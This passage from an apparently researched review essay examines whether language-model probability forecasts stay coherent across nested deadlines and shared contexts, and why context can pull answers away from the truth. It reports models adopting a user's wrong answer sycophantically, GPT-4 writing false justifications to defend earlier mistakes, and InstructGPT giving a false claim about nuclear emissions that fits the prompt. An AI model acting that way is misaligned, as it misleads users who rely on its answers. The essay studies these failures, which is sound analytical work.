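The Consequence check covers any implication, and Paleka and colleagues report no separate result for pairs that differ only in deadline. Their instructions for checking the pairs include two valid examples, neither of which compares two deadlines. One is that a computer that can receive emails must be connected to the internet, and the other is that an outbreak that infects more than 15 people per 100,000 also infects more than 10. Pairs with different deadlines would also qualify, but the published rates don't show how often models fail on them. Models might find these pairs easier, since the questions would differ only in the date. But nearby deadlines also have similar probabilities, so a small error can put them in the wrong order, and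 many of those reversals would be too small to reach the threshold.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Because the outcomes of the 2024 questions were known, Paleka and colleagues could compare each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score. They left out forecasters that scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency and inaccuracy rise together in a straight line.

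The correlation was strongest for Cond, at 0.92 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The paper's introduction mentions correlations above 0.9 for some checks, but its results table contains only one, the 0.92 for Cond. For Consequence, the correlation was 0.51 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.21 on the news questions. For Negation, it was 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions, forecasters that were more consistent about negation tended to be less accurate.

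The forecasters' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, predict their Brier scores about as well as Consequence does, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. There were also at most fifteen forecasters, several of them built on the same model. The table contains 40 correlations for individual checks, and the largest of 40 would usually be smaller if the experiment were repeated.

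Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. If so, making a model more consistent would not necessarily make it more accurate. Their method for improving consistency, ArbitrageForecaster, did not reliably improve accuracy.

### New evidence and bets

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) also tested conditional probabilities, in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*. Their test used records from a diabetes dataset and did not involve deadlines. They split each patient's measurements at random into two groups. A model saw one group and answered T or F for diabetes, then saw the rest in a second turn of the same conversation and answered again. The researchers used the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens "T" and "F", because the models often refused to write a percentage.

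They also obtained each model's estimates of how likely the new measurements were with diabetes and without it. By Bayes' rule, these two likelihoods and the first probability determine what the second probability should be. The mean squared difference between that figure and the model's second answer ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B to about 0.25 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Pal and colleagues describe these results as mismatches of about 24% and 50%, which are the square roots of the mean squared gaps. In their abstract, they report an average difference of up to 30%. Both descriptions can be right, because squaring gives large gaps more weight than a plain average does.

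The "correct" probability here is correct only relative to the model's other answers. If the model estimated the likelihoods poorly, the calculated probability would be poor too, and the second answer might be better. However, for every model except GPT-4o, both the calculated probability and the model's first answer predicted the actual diagnosis better than its second answer did. Most of these models therefore got worse when they saw more of the patient's record. Because the second answer came in the same conversation as the first, the test cannot show whether the earlier text contributed to the decline.

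The models that followed Bayes' rule more closely also diagnosed more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across the seven models. This fits the high figure for Cond, but seven models is a very small sample.

In a second experiment, Pal and colleagues asked models to estimate probabilities for open Metaculus questions and then had them bet at the market's probability. A model that gives an event a 30% chance should bet against it when the market's probability is 50%. No model bet in line with its own estimates more than 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT models bet against their own estimates in most cases.

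A sensible forecaster might treat the market's probability as new information and move towards it, but would switch sides only by moving past it. Someone who moves from 30% to 45% should still bet against the event at 50%, and someone who moves all the way to 50% has no reason to bet. The bets were not random either. Models bet in the same direction about 85 to 90% of the time under two different payoff rules, and most could bet correctly on a fair coin toss. The bets seem to have followed something fairly stable that the elicited probabilities did not capture. This makes it hard to treat a model's probability as its belief, even if its probabilities never fall as the time horizon lengthens.

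### Survival over longer periods

Survival predictions in medicine also use nested time horizons, giving the chance that a patient is still alive after one year, two years and so on. One minus that chance is *F*(*t*), the probability of death by each deadline. Since *F*(*t*) can't fall as the deadline gets later, a survival curve can't rise.

Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, had language models predict cancer patients' survival from short written descriptions based on their records. The patients came from two groups of American hospitals and had one of five cancers. The researchers compared the predictions with those of random survival forests, statistical models trained on patient records for each type of cancer.

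GPT-5.6-Sol, a recent OpenAI model, came surprisingly close to the trained model in predicting individual survival times. For lung cancer in one group, its average error was 2.35 years, against 2.16 for the trained model. For prostate cancer in the same group, its average error was smaller, at 5.52 years against 6.58. It was worse than the trained model at ranking patients by risk for every cancer in both groups. Its answers were fairly stable, with a patient's predicted survival over ten years typically varying by about 0.23 years between runs.

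The model's errors grew with the length of the period. Its average predicted curves were closest to the real ones over the first three years in one group and the first five in the other. Beyond those years, it increasingly underestimated survival for nearly every cancer. In the notation of the nuclear question, its *F*(*t*) was too high at the late deadlines.

That is direct evidence about accuracy at successive deadlines, but it doesn't show a contradiction, because a curve can fall too fast without ever rising. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues compare average predicted curves with the real ones, which also can't show whether the individual predictions were monotone. An average over many patients can fall smoothly even if the curves for some of them rise.

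## What changes when related questions share one context

Related questions can share a context in two ways. A user can put them all in one prompt, so that the model has every question before it writes any answer. Or the user can ask them in sequence, waiting for each answer before typing the next question. simeon_c asked his nuclear questions in sequence, so the shared context could have affected only the answers after the first.

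When a user asks the questions together, even the first answer can take the other questions into account. The model writes its answers one after another, so later answers can also depend on earlier ones.

The order of the questions matters even for a model that never breaks monotonicity. Suppose that in separate sessions a model would answer 10% for one year, 8% for two and 12% for three. A user then asks all three questions in one session, and the model changes each answer only as much as it must to stay consistent with its earlier ones. If the user starts with one year and works up, the answers are 10%, 10% and 12%. If the user starts with three years and works down, the model answers 12%, then 8% for two years, and has to lower its one-year answer to 8%. Both lists are coherent, and no check on either list alone would reveal that the one-year figure depended on the order of the questions.

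### Fourteen questions about one day's trading

The most detailed evidence is about questions asked together. Andrews and Sarkar showed models a stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, and asked about the return on the next trading day. Cut-offs at −1, 0 and 1 divide the returns into four ranges. Every combination of ranges is an event, except the empty one and the one containing all four, which leaves 2⁴ − 2 = 14 events. Some are nested, since a return below −1 is also below 0, and a return below 0 is also below 1. Asking whether the return will be below −1, 0 or 1 therefore has the same structure as the nuclear questions, with cut-offs in place of dates.

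The sample covers 50 trading dates between August and December 2025, with two stocks per date, for a total of 100 stock-days. In the baseline, each question had its own session. Most experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. OpenAI released it ten days before the sample begins, so its training data is unlikely to include the outcomes.

In one unusually bad set of answers, the model gave a 40.00% chance of a return between −1 and 0, a 38.33% chance of one between 0 and 1, and an 81.67% chance of one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to 78.33%. A bettor who buys a third of a unit on each narrow range and sells a third of a unit on the wide one at these prices makes about 0.011 units whatever the stock does.

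On the linear-programme measure, GPT-OSS-120B's average arbitrage profit was much smaller, at 0.0021. Making a set of 14 answers coherent therefore meant changing at least one of them by about a fifth of a percentage point on average. The profit was 0.01 or more on 6 of the 100 stock-days.

That was the best result among 15 models. Mistral Small 3.2 had the worst, 0.1994, which is nearly a hundred times as high. A model that answered 50% to all 14 questions would pass several of the simpler checks, but it would score 0.25 here, worse than any of them, because its probabilities for the four ranges would add up to 200%.

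More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between arbitrage profit and Brier score. The Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, however, and of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy. The correlation is also harder to interpret because several models had training data from after the sample period. A model that had memorized what a stock did could be both accurate and coherent without being good at forecasting.

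Coherence also got worse when the questions had more logical connections. Adding events to a set cannot lower the arbitrage profit, so Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of equal size. Each set contained the four ranges for one stock and four joint events, such as "stock A falls in this range and stock B in that one". In some sets, the four joint events added up exactly to one of the ranges, which created an extra equation for the answers to satisfy. The arbitrage profit was about 0.001 higher for those sets than for sets whose joint events were spread over different ranges. When the sets used two days instead of two stocks, the difference was about 0.002.

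### Asking all fourteen at once

The researchers then changed the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B while keeping the same 14 events.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| All 14 questions in one prompt | falls almost to zero |
| Each question together with its complement | falls |
| Loosely related questions in pairs | rises |
| Adds how often past returns fell in each range | falls |
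| Tells the model to count those frequencies itself | rises a lot |
| Adds the company's name | rises slightly |
| Adds the company's name and a news headline | rises a lot |

When all 14 questions were in one prompt, the remaining incoherence was about as large as rounding to four decimal places would produce. This is likely because the model could assign a probability to each of the four ranges and add these to get the other ten answers. To be coherent across separate sessions, it would have to arrive at the same four probabilities every time.

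Pairing a question with its complement helps less, because the prompt contains only one of the relevant relations. The model can make "below 0" and "0 or above" add up to 100%, but it can't check "below 0" against the two ranges that make it up, because those questions are in other sessions.

The loosely related pairs were events that either overlapped or excluded each other, but neither event contained the other. Such events constrain each other very little. For example, the chance of a return below 0 and the chance of one between −1 and 1 could be almost any two numbers. Asking about these pairs in one prompt made the answers less coherent, so sharing a context is not enough to help. The benefit seems to depend on including the particular questions whose answers determine one another. Neither kind of pair was nested, so these results do not show what would happen if a user asked about just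 two successive thresholds or deadlines in one prompt.

Putting all 14 questions in one prompt could also help because the model can count the past frequencies once and use the same numbers for every answer. In separate sessions, incoherence fell when each session was given the same four frequencies, but rose when the model was told to count them itself, perhaps because each session then made its own errors or adjustments.

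Random variation explains little of the baseline incoherence. For 95% of the questions, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five runs, and averaging the runs improved coherence only modestly. The model was therefore mostly repeating the same incompatible numbers. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) reports a similar result for Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. When Jev was asked separately about a statement and its negation, the sum of its two probabilities differed from 100% by 6.4 percentage points on average, about five times the gap expected from variation between repeated calls.

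### Coffee, a phone battery and a gut feeling

Andrews and Sarkar also inserted short notes from the person requesting the forecast, which should have made little or no difference to it. Most of these notes made the answers significantly less coherent, even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the person's phone battery was at 70%. Incoherence rose most with a note expressing optimism and one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of "around 70%". At worst, the notes raised the arbitrage profit about tenfold.

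Some of the notes could contain a little information, since someone who is optimistic about a stock may have a reason. A model could sensibly raise its probability of a gain in response, but to stay coherent it should then lower its probability of a loss by the same amount. The increase in arbitrage profit shows that the model did not adjust its answers consistently.

A small pull towards 70% would be enough to produce an effect of this size. Take a coherent forecaster who gives the four ranges 16%, 34%, 34% and 16%, and move each answer one-twentieth of the way to 70%. The answers become 18.7%, 35.8%, 35.8% and 18.7%, which add up to 109%. A bettor who sells a quarter of a unit on each range collects 0.2725 and pays out 0.25, for a profit of 0.0225. That is about ten times GPT-OSS-120B's baseline. (The numbers are invented, and the real pull need not have been the same for every question.)

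Nested timeline questions would not expose this error, because the answers can look consistent even when an irrelevant number has influenced all of them. The same pull towards 70% turns the constant-hazard answers of 10%, 19% and 27.1% into 13%, 21.6% and 29.2%. These still rise, so they are coherent, although the answer for the first year is now almost a third too high. A stronger pull would bring the answers closer together, and a small random error could then put them in the wrong order. A pull that affected some answers more than others could reverse the order without any random error.

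Other changes to the context had effects that are hard to explain. Adding a second stock's history made the answers about the first stock less coherent. The model's forecasts for the first day were more coherent when the instructions asked it to think about the next three days than when they mentioned only the next two. The rules of probability don't predict this difference, and it is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from any single prompt.

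All of these experiments concern stock returns, and all the ones that varied the grouping or notes used GPT-OSS-120B. That model was the most coherent of the 15 when questions were asked in separate sessions, so a model like Mistral Small 3.2 might benefit less, or much more, from seeing all the questions together.

The experiments also did not directly test nested deadlines. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day two, five or ten years ahead, the average profit was 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, respectively. Each figure covers only the answers about that one day, and none compares the chance of an event within two years with its chance within five, so they are not evidence about monotonicity over time.

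The multi-day questions are closer to questions about nested time horizons. Some ask for the chance that a stock falls on day one, on both of the first two days, or on all of the first three. That chance cannot rise as days are added, and subtracting it from one gives the chance of at least one day without a fall by each deadline. But the published scores combine these questions with many others, so they do not show how often the model broke this rule.

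### Prophet Arena's near-perfect scores

Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark, has a separate score for nested events. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions from the prediction market Kalshi. A typical set asks whether Bitcoin's price will exceed $200,000 and whether it will exceed $220,000. The higher level should never get the higher probability.

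Their logical-chain score arranges such outcomes from the most to the least demanding. For a chain of *T* outcomes, the score is the fraction of the *T* − 1 adjacent pairs in which the more demanding outcome's probability is no higher than the other's. The researchers average this score over the chains in each event and over all events with at least one chain. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the chains.

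All 21 models and settings in the published comparison scored above 0.9, with Grok-3-Mini lowest at 0.901. GPT-5 scored 0.999 at its high reasoning setting, 0.990 at medium and 0.962 at minimal, so extra reasoning seems to have helped. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models' logical reasoning is mature.

That conclusion is too strong, because the prompt makes the task much easier. It lists all the outcomes of an event together and asks for a probability for each. It also includes the latest market prices, which traders have a reason to keep in order, because they can profit when a less likely outcome costs more than a more likely one. A model could get nearly full marks by copying these prices. The scores are good evidence that most models can keep nested probabilities in order when the prompt includes all the questions and a set of sensible numbers, but they are no evidence that the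 models would do so when asked each question separately.

Many chains can also contain an error even when most adjacent pairs are in the right order. GPT-4o scored 0.930, so about 7% of its adjacent pairs were in the wrong order. A chain of ten outcomes has nine adjacent pairs, so if the errors were independent, only about half of such chains (0.93⁹ ≈ 0.52) would be free of errors. Real errors may cluster in a few chains, which would leave more chains without any.

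GPT-4o's failure rate on Consequence in separate sessions was also 7%, but the matching rates don't show that sharing a prompt made no difference, because Paleka and colleagues ignore small reversals while Prophet Arena counts every one. To isolate the effect of sharing, a study would have to ask the same model the same questions both in one prompt and in separate sessions.

### The same questions in separate chats and in one dialogue

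Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, made that comparison for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. They tested monotonicity and the two rules behind the Negation and Paraphrase checks, using ten sets of forecasting questions for each rule. Each monotonicity set contained six nested events.

In separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the sets. For example, Gemini gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's stock would close below $150 on some day in 2026 but a 90% chance that it would close below $140. Gemma made the same mistake, giving 70% and 80%.

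In a single dialogue, all three models broke the rules much less often. Gemini broke a rule in three of the 30 sets, and Gemma in one. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the elementary rules, but break them in separate chats because nothing connects one chat with another.

The comparison is small, and it counts violations strictly. Six nested events form 15 pairs, and even a slight deviation in one pair makes the whole set count as a violation. The rates therefore look worse than those of Paleka and colleagues, but strict counting cannot explain the improvement in the shared dialogue, because it applies to both conditions.

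This is the best evidence that a shared context can improve the order of nested probabilities. It counts against the simplest reading of the nuclear test, which is that earlier answers in the context generally make later ones inconsistent. But the nested examples that Filbry and colleagues print differ in a price or a percentage, not in the deadline. They also describe the questions as asked "jointly within a single chat", which could mean either one prompt with all the questions or a series of turns. If the questions all came at once, the improvement may not carry over to simeon_c's procedure.

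As the answers become more coherent, they may also become less accurate. After answering 80% for a close below $150, Gemini could restore the order by giving 80% or less for a close below $140. But if an earlier answer is badly wrong, a model that stays consistent with it can get later answers wrong too.

### When the first answer is already fixed

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that asks nested timeline questions in sequence and compares the answers with those from separate sessions. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) reports a related experiment with yes-or-no questions. It tested 22 models with publicly available weights on 120 subjects, including activities, foods, animals and social groups. Each subject had six questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. The experiment used every ordered pair of questions about the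 same subject, which gave 30 pairs per subject and 3,600 in all.

Armstrong did not let the model choose its first answer. He put "Yes" or "No" into the conversation as the model's own reply, asked the second question and read off the token probabilities. The measure of influence, which he calls coupling, is

κ = log(*P*(Yes)/*P*(No)) after a first answer of "Yes" − log(*P*(Yes)/*P*(No)) after a first answer of "No".

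If "Yes" is twice as probable as "No" after a first reply of "Yes", and the two are equally probable after a first reply of "No", the coupling is log 2, or about 0.69. The two conversations differ only in the single token of the first reply, so that token must account for the difference. simeon_c's test lacked this kind of control.

The inserted reply did change the answers to different questions about the same subject. A "Yes" made a later "Yes" more likely for some pairs of questions and less likely for others. Armstrong found that most of the effect depended on a single direction in each model's internal activations, and at most 17% of the effect remained when he removed it. Pushing the activations a fixed distance along this direction moved the second answer the opposite way for up to 21% of questions in models with only their original training, and for 14 to 49% in the versions trained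 to follow instructions. In one small Qwen model, changing the general instructions at the start of the conversation reversed the sign of the internal mechanism that reads the earlier answer.

Some influence of this kind is harmless. If a model has just said that chess is a sport, it may reasonably use the same broad meaning of "sport" in the next question. An earlier percentage could help keep nested answers in order. But an inserted answer is not evidence about the world, and a model that treats it as evidence will go wrong whenever the answer is wrong. Armstrong's results concern token probabilities for "Yes" and "No", and the same models might react differently to a percentage they had written earlier.

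In an informal experiment, the experimenter asked GPT-4o for the probability that AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, would be solved before 2040, then repeated the question in the same conversation. The percentage tended to fall if the prompt had asked the model to reassure its audience and to rise otherwise. Neither change was justified, since the deadline stayed the same and the model received no new evidence. The experimenter guessed that the model took the repetition as a sign that the user wanted a different number, but this can't be confirmed without figures for the successive answers or a comparison with other ways of continuing the conversation.

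Experiments that vary the order of related probability questions have given mixed results. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model estimated the probability of a hypothesis before and after considering some evidence, and how likely that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true or false. Both models' estimates changed substantially depending on whether they gave these likelihoods before or after the other probabilities. Rewording one of the scenarios had no detectable effect on the final probabilities.

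OpenAI's o3 was less sensitive to question order in an experiment on board games. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) asked it for the chance of a draw and for the chance that the first player would win if there were no draw. Reversing the two questions made little difference to the expected payoff calculated from the answers. But that payoff combines both probabilities, so changes in the two answers could have partly cancelled out.

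## Why fitting the context can pull an answer away from the truth

Armstrong's inserted "Yes" changed the models' later answers even though it contained no information about the world. In an account of InstructGPT, simeon_c argues from how language models learn that the model tends to produce text that fits what came before, which could explain such effects in general.

In its original training, called pretraining, a model predicts the next token of texts that people wrote. If it gave the actual next token a probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*, whether the text is true or false. Suppose that 49% of the texts containing a certain passage continue with a false statement and 51% with a true one. The model then gets its lowest average penalty by assigning the two continuations exactly those probabilities. The logarithmic penalty is a proper scoring rule, like the squared error used for forecasts,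 but here it scores predictions about text.

People also tend to stay on one side of an argument. Someone who has just given five arguments against nuclear power is unlikely to add one in its favour. The opening of a text therefore affects what is likely to come next, because it indicates what kind of author is writing.

Some invented numbers show how large the change can be. Suppose that opponents wrote 10% of all texts about nuclear power, and that 60% of their texts contain the claim that its carbon emissions are scientifically disputed, compared with 5% of the other texts. Without further context, the chance that a text contains this claim is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 10.5%. Suppose also that opponents wrote 80% of the texts that open with five arguments against nuclear power. After such an opening, the chance is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 49%. The opening contains no evidence about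 emissions, but a model that predicts text well should still give the false claim almost five times the probability.

An early forum post, *GPT-3, belief, and consistency*, makes a similar argument about style. If school science books and flat-earth rants are written differently, GPT-3's answer about the shape of the Earth may depend on which the prompt resembles. The post compares GPT-3 to a library, which can hold two books that contradict each other. A commenter replied that this was an empirical claim and that people shouldn't hold strong views on it without testing it.

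### Two prompts about nuclear power

simeon_c's best-known example comes close to such a test. He had InstructGPT make the strongest case against nuclear power and then asked it a factual question about nuclear power and the climate. The model answered that there was no scientific consensus on whether nuclear plants emit a significant amount of CO₂, which is false. When it had first made the case for nuclear power, it correctly answered that nuclear power was not a major contributor to climate change.

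None of the five arguments against nuclear power mentioned greenhouse gases, so a correct answer would not have contradicted them. The false answer matched the text's position against nuclear power rather than any particular sentence in it. This is to be expected if the model uses the opening to infer what kind of author is writing.

simeon_c inferred that the model knew the true answer and gave a false one because of the context. The two prompts don't quite establish this. After a case for nuclear power, the true answer is also the one that fits, so a model that knew nothing about emissions and always took the side of the preceding text could have produced both answers. The test needed a third prompt, with the question alone. He also noted that he could produce such examples only by asking about an argument that appeared in at least one of the two cases, so the effect may not extend to every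 question on the topic.

In another example, he used a high sampling temperature to get a false claim from the model, then asked about it as if he didn't know the answer. The model wrote a serious-looking argument for its claim. When he objected and cited the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, the model switched to a different argument. This example resembles the nuclear-conflict sequence more closely because the model itself wrote the misleading earlier text.

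### Likely answers that are false

A model can also give a false answer when nothing in the prompt suggests it. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to elicit "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that are likely given the text a model trained on. Some people answer each question wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 wrote that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest wrote that you will have seven years of bad luck.

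The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A human with internet access was truthful on 94% of the 250 questions they answered. Lin and colleagues counted replies such as "No comment" as truthful, so they also measured how many answers were both truthful and informative, which was 21% for the model and 87% for the human. Changing the prompt had a large effect on how often GPT-3 was truthful but not on how often it was both truthful and informative, so the extra truthful answers must have been mostly evasions.

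Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. This makes sense if larger models are better at reproducing human text, including its misconceptions. However, the researchers had tested 437 of the questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, so models might have failed the remaining questions because of odd wording. To check, the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores. Both results suggest that the misconceptions mattered more than the wording.

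These scores are for models from 2021. InstructGPT and other models from around that time did better on TruthfulQA, though still far worse than the human. Progress since then has been uneven. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites two studies that used TruthfulQA alongside other benchmarks and found more false statements from reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. A high score from a current model would be hard to interpret, because the questions and answers have been public for five years and may be in its training data.

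### Defending an earlier mistake

TruthfulQA shows that the likely answer can be false, but it doesn't test whether one error leads to another. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tests this on ChatGPT and GPT-4 with 1,500 yes-or-no questions. Some ask whether a number is prime, others whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given university, and the rest whether a list of flights connects two cities.

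ChatGPT and GPT-4 began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before showing any reasoning. These problems take several steps, and a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces its first token, so many of the first words were wrong. ChatGPT got about 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 about 17%.

The models then wrote justifications for their wrong answers. GPT-4, for example, wrote that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, though the product is actually 9685. In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of the false claims from its own justifications when asked about them in a new session, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing, where a hallucination is a fluent but false statement. They suggest this happens because training teaches models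 to write continuations consistent with the preceding text.

Every claim in the second stage was false, so the correct answer was always "No", and a model biased towards "No" would have appeared to recognise its mistakes. Such a bias cannot fully explain GPT-4's result, because GPT-4 had wrongly answered "Yes" to more than half of the senator and flight questions. Including some true claims would have shown how much the bias contributed.

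There is better evidence that the early "Yes" or "No" caused the errors. When the models were prompted to think step by step, the error rate fell to zero on the senator questions and to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. The models could solve most of these problems if they worked through them before answering.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked the factual claims in long answers from the Qwen3 family. A claim was more likely to lack support if the previous claim had lacked it: 1.08 times as likely in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in the eight-billion-parameter model.

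The paper's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is too broad. On one of its test sets, from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, the share of supported claims rose from 37% to 75%, and the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%. Calculated from these figures and the ratios, the chance of an unsupported claim after another unsupported one also fell, from about 80% to about 50%. Larger models made fewer errors in both cases, but the gap between the two chances grew from about 6 points to about 21. Part of the gap may come from difficult subjects, where a model is likely to make several errors in a row. Chakrabarti found that the gap remained in responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims, so difficult subjects are less likely to be the whole explanation.

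*PHRBench* (2026) avoids that problem by putting the errors into the prompt. It pairs 460 science and programming questions with an accurate background passage and with several false ones. Across 18 models, accuracy averaged 7.7 points lower with the false passages than with the accurate one, and GPT-5.2 dropped from 61.6% to 44.7%. Some of the difference may be help from the accurate passage, since the comparison is not with a prompt that has no passage. Larger models in several families lost more, even though they also corrected the false passage more often. Llama 3.1 lost 2.3 points at 8 billion parameters and 7.5 at 70 billion. The larger model had more accuracy to lose, but it also lost a larger share of it, 15% against 7%.

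Reasoning before the answer doesn't remove the problem, because the reasoning becomes part of the context. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes models that get a fact wrong while reasoning but state it correctly when asked about it separately. More capable models make fewer errors from missing knowledge, but many of these context-dependent errors remain. *MM-Snowball* (2026) reports a similar tendency in conversations about images, where models followed a false description from earlier in the dialogue instead of relying on the picture.

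### Where the false answer takes over

simeon_c proposed looking inside GPT-J or GPT-NeoX, two models with public weights, to see whether true statements and merely plausible ones look different there. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, ran a related experiment on both of these models and nine others. They gave each model up to 40 labelled examples of a task, such as deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative, and made the labels either all correct or all wrong in a consistent way. After 40 wrong examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower than after 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples had taught, so it was copying a pattern and not just guessing.

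A language model processes text through a series of layers. The researchers used a method called the logit lens, which converts the network's internal state after any layer into token probabilities, as though the network ended there. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar with correct and wrong examples up to about layer 13, then diverged. With wrong examples, the later layers reduced accuracy from 47.7% after layer 16 to 37.4% for the whole network.

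Attention heads, the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier tokens, caused much of the loss in accuracy. Halawi and colleagues found five heads in GPT-J that attended to the incorrect labels of similar examples and made those labels more likely. Disabling these five, about 1% of all the heads, reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect examples by 38.9% on average over 14 datasets, and barely affected accuracy with correct examples. Disabling five random heads had little effect.

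A network that gives a wrong answer may not have worked out the right one first. Stopping early closed only a little over a third of the gap in GPT-J, whose accuracy with correct examples was 65.5%. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong answer, and seven models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average. Llama 3.1 8B began to favor the user's answer at around layer 19. (*Not Just RLHF* (2026) works through an example in which the wrong answer takes the lead at layer 17.) But Llama never strongly preferred the correct answer at any layer. Despite the title *When Truth Is Overridden*, the user's opinion seems to have stopped the correct answer from forming, at least in this model.

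### When following the context is right

Context often contains good evidence. A user may supply a fact the model lacks or correct one that is out of date, and a model that ignored this information would be much less useful. Whether a changed answer is a mistake therefore depends on the evidence in the context.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested how well recent models make this distinction. They took questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the claim more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy increased. The user's mistaken belief had about the same influence even when the prompt said that only a private grader would see the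 answer. The effect can therefore be explained without a wish to please the user or training that imitates such a wish.

Older models were worse at this. Whether users described themselves as beginners or as professors made almost no difference in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. But the two experiments are not directly comparable, because a user's self-description is weaker evidence than an outside source with a known record.

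Opus 5 was much harder to mislead than Sonnet 5, but it was also much harder to correct. In a set where half of the claims were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the claim came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Instructions not to defer to the user made the models less likely to adopt both false and correct claims. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) raises a similar concern about disabling the heads that copy false labels, because those heads also contribute to useful abilities, including addition in base 8.

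A model's own earlier answer of "10%" adds no evidence about nuclear conflict, although a 10% estimate from a forecaster with a good record would deserve some weight as evidence. The model's next answer should still either be consistent with the earlier one or openly revise it.

Training after pretraining can also reward correct answers directly, which weakens the argument from next-token prediction by an amount that depends on the scoring. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common training and evaluation methods reward guessing. If a correct answer gets one point and everything else gets zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Such scoring favours true answers over false ones, but also plausible guesses over admissions of ignorance. Human ratings create a different problem,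 because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with their views.

### What the argument predicts for nested deadlines

The evidence supports the claim that an earlier error can lead to later ones, but it doesn't show that this process made the nuclear-conflict answers inconsistent. When people write down the chance of an event within one, two and three years, the numbers usually rise, so after an answer of 10% for one year, 15% for two would both fit the context and satisfy monotonicity. A preference for fit should therefore make contradictions less common. Consistent with this, Filbry and colleagues found fewer violations when related questions shared a dialogue.

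Fitting the context is more likely to produce a list of probabilities that is coherent but wrong than one that contradicts itself. ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote false justifications that agreed with their first answers, and a model could similarly give a bad first percentage and then build the others on it. It could also follow a neat pattern such as 10%, 20%, 30% and so on, which looks natural and breaks no rule but implies a hazard that rises every year. Fitting the context would cause a contradiction only if the context made a falling list look natural, for instance because an earlier series of numbers had fallen.

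If InstructGPT's percentages did fall, other causes are at least as plausible. Each of them would leave a different trace in a suitable experiment.

| Possible cause | Typical answers for one, two and three years | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the last number, or staying close to it | 10%, 10%, 10% | If the tester changes the first answer to 40%, later answers move towards 40% |
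| Weak arithmetic | irregular | The model gets the total wrong even when the prompt gives the risk for each year |
| Misreading the period | 10%, 9%, 8.1% | The fall disappears when the question says "at any time before" a given date |
| Ignoring the length of the period | 10%, 10%, 10% | Fresh sessions give almost the same answer for one year and for ten |
| Preference for fit | 10%, 20%, 30% | Later answers continue whatever pattern the tester has inserted |

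In a shared session, a model can give the same percentage for every period either by copying an earlier answer or by ignoring the length of the period. Copying is impossible in a fresh session, where there is no earlier number to copy. Three equal percentages are coherent, so neither behavior makes the probability fall as the period gets longer unless the model also makes another error.

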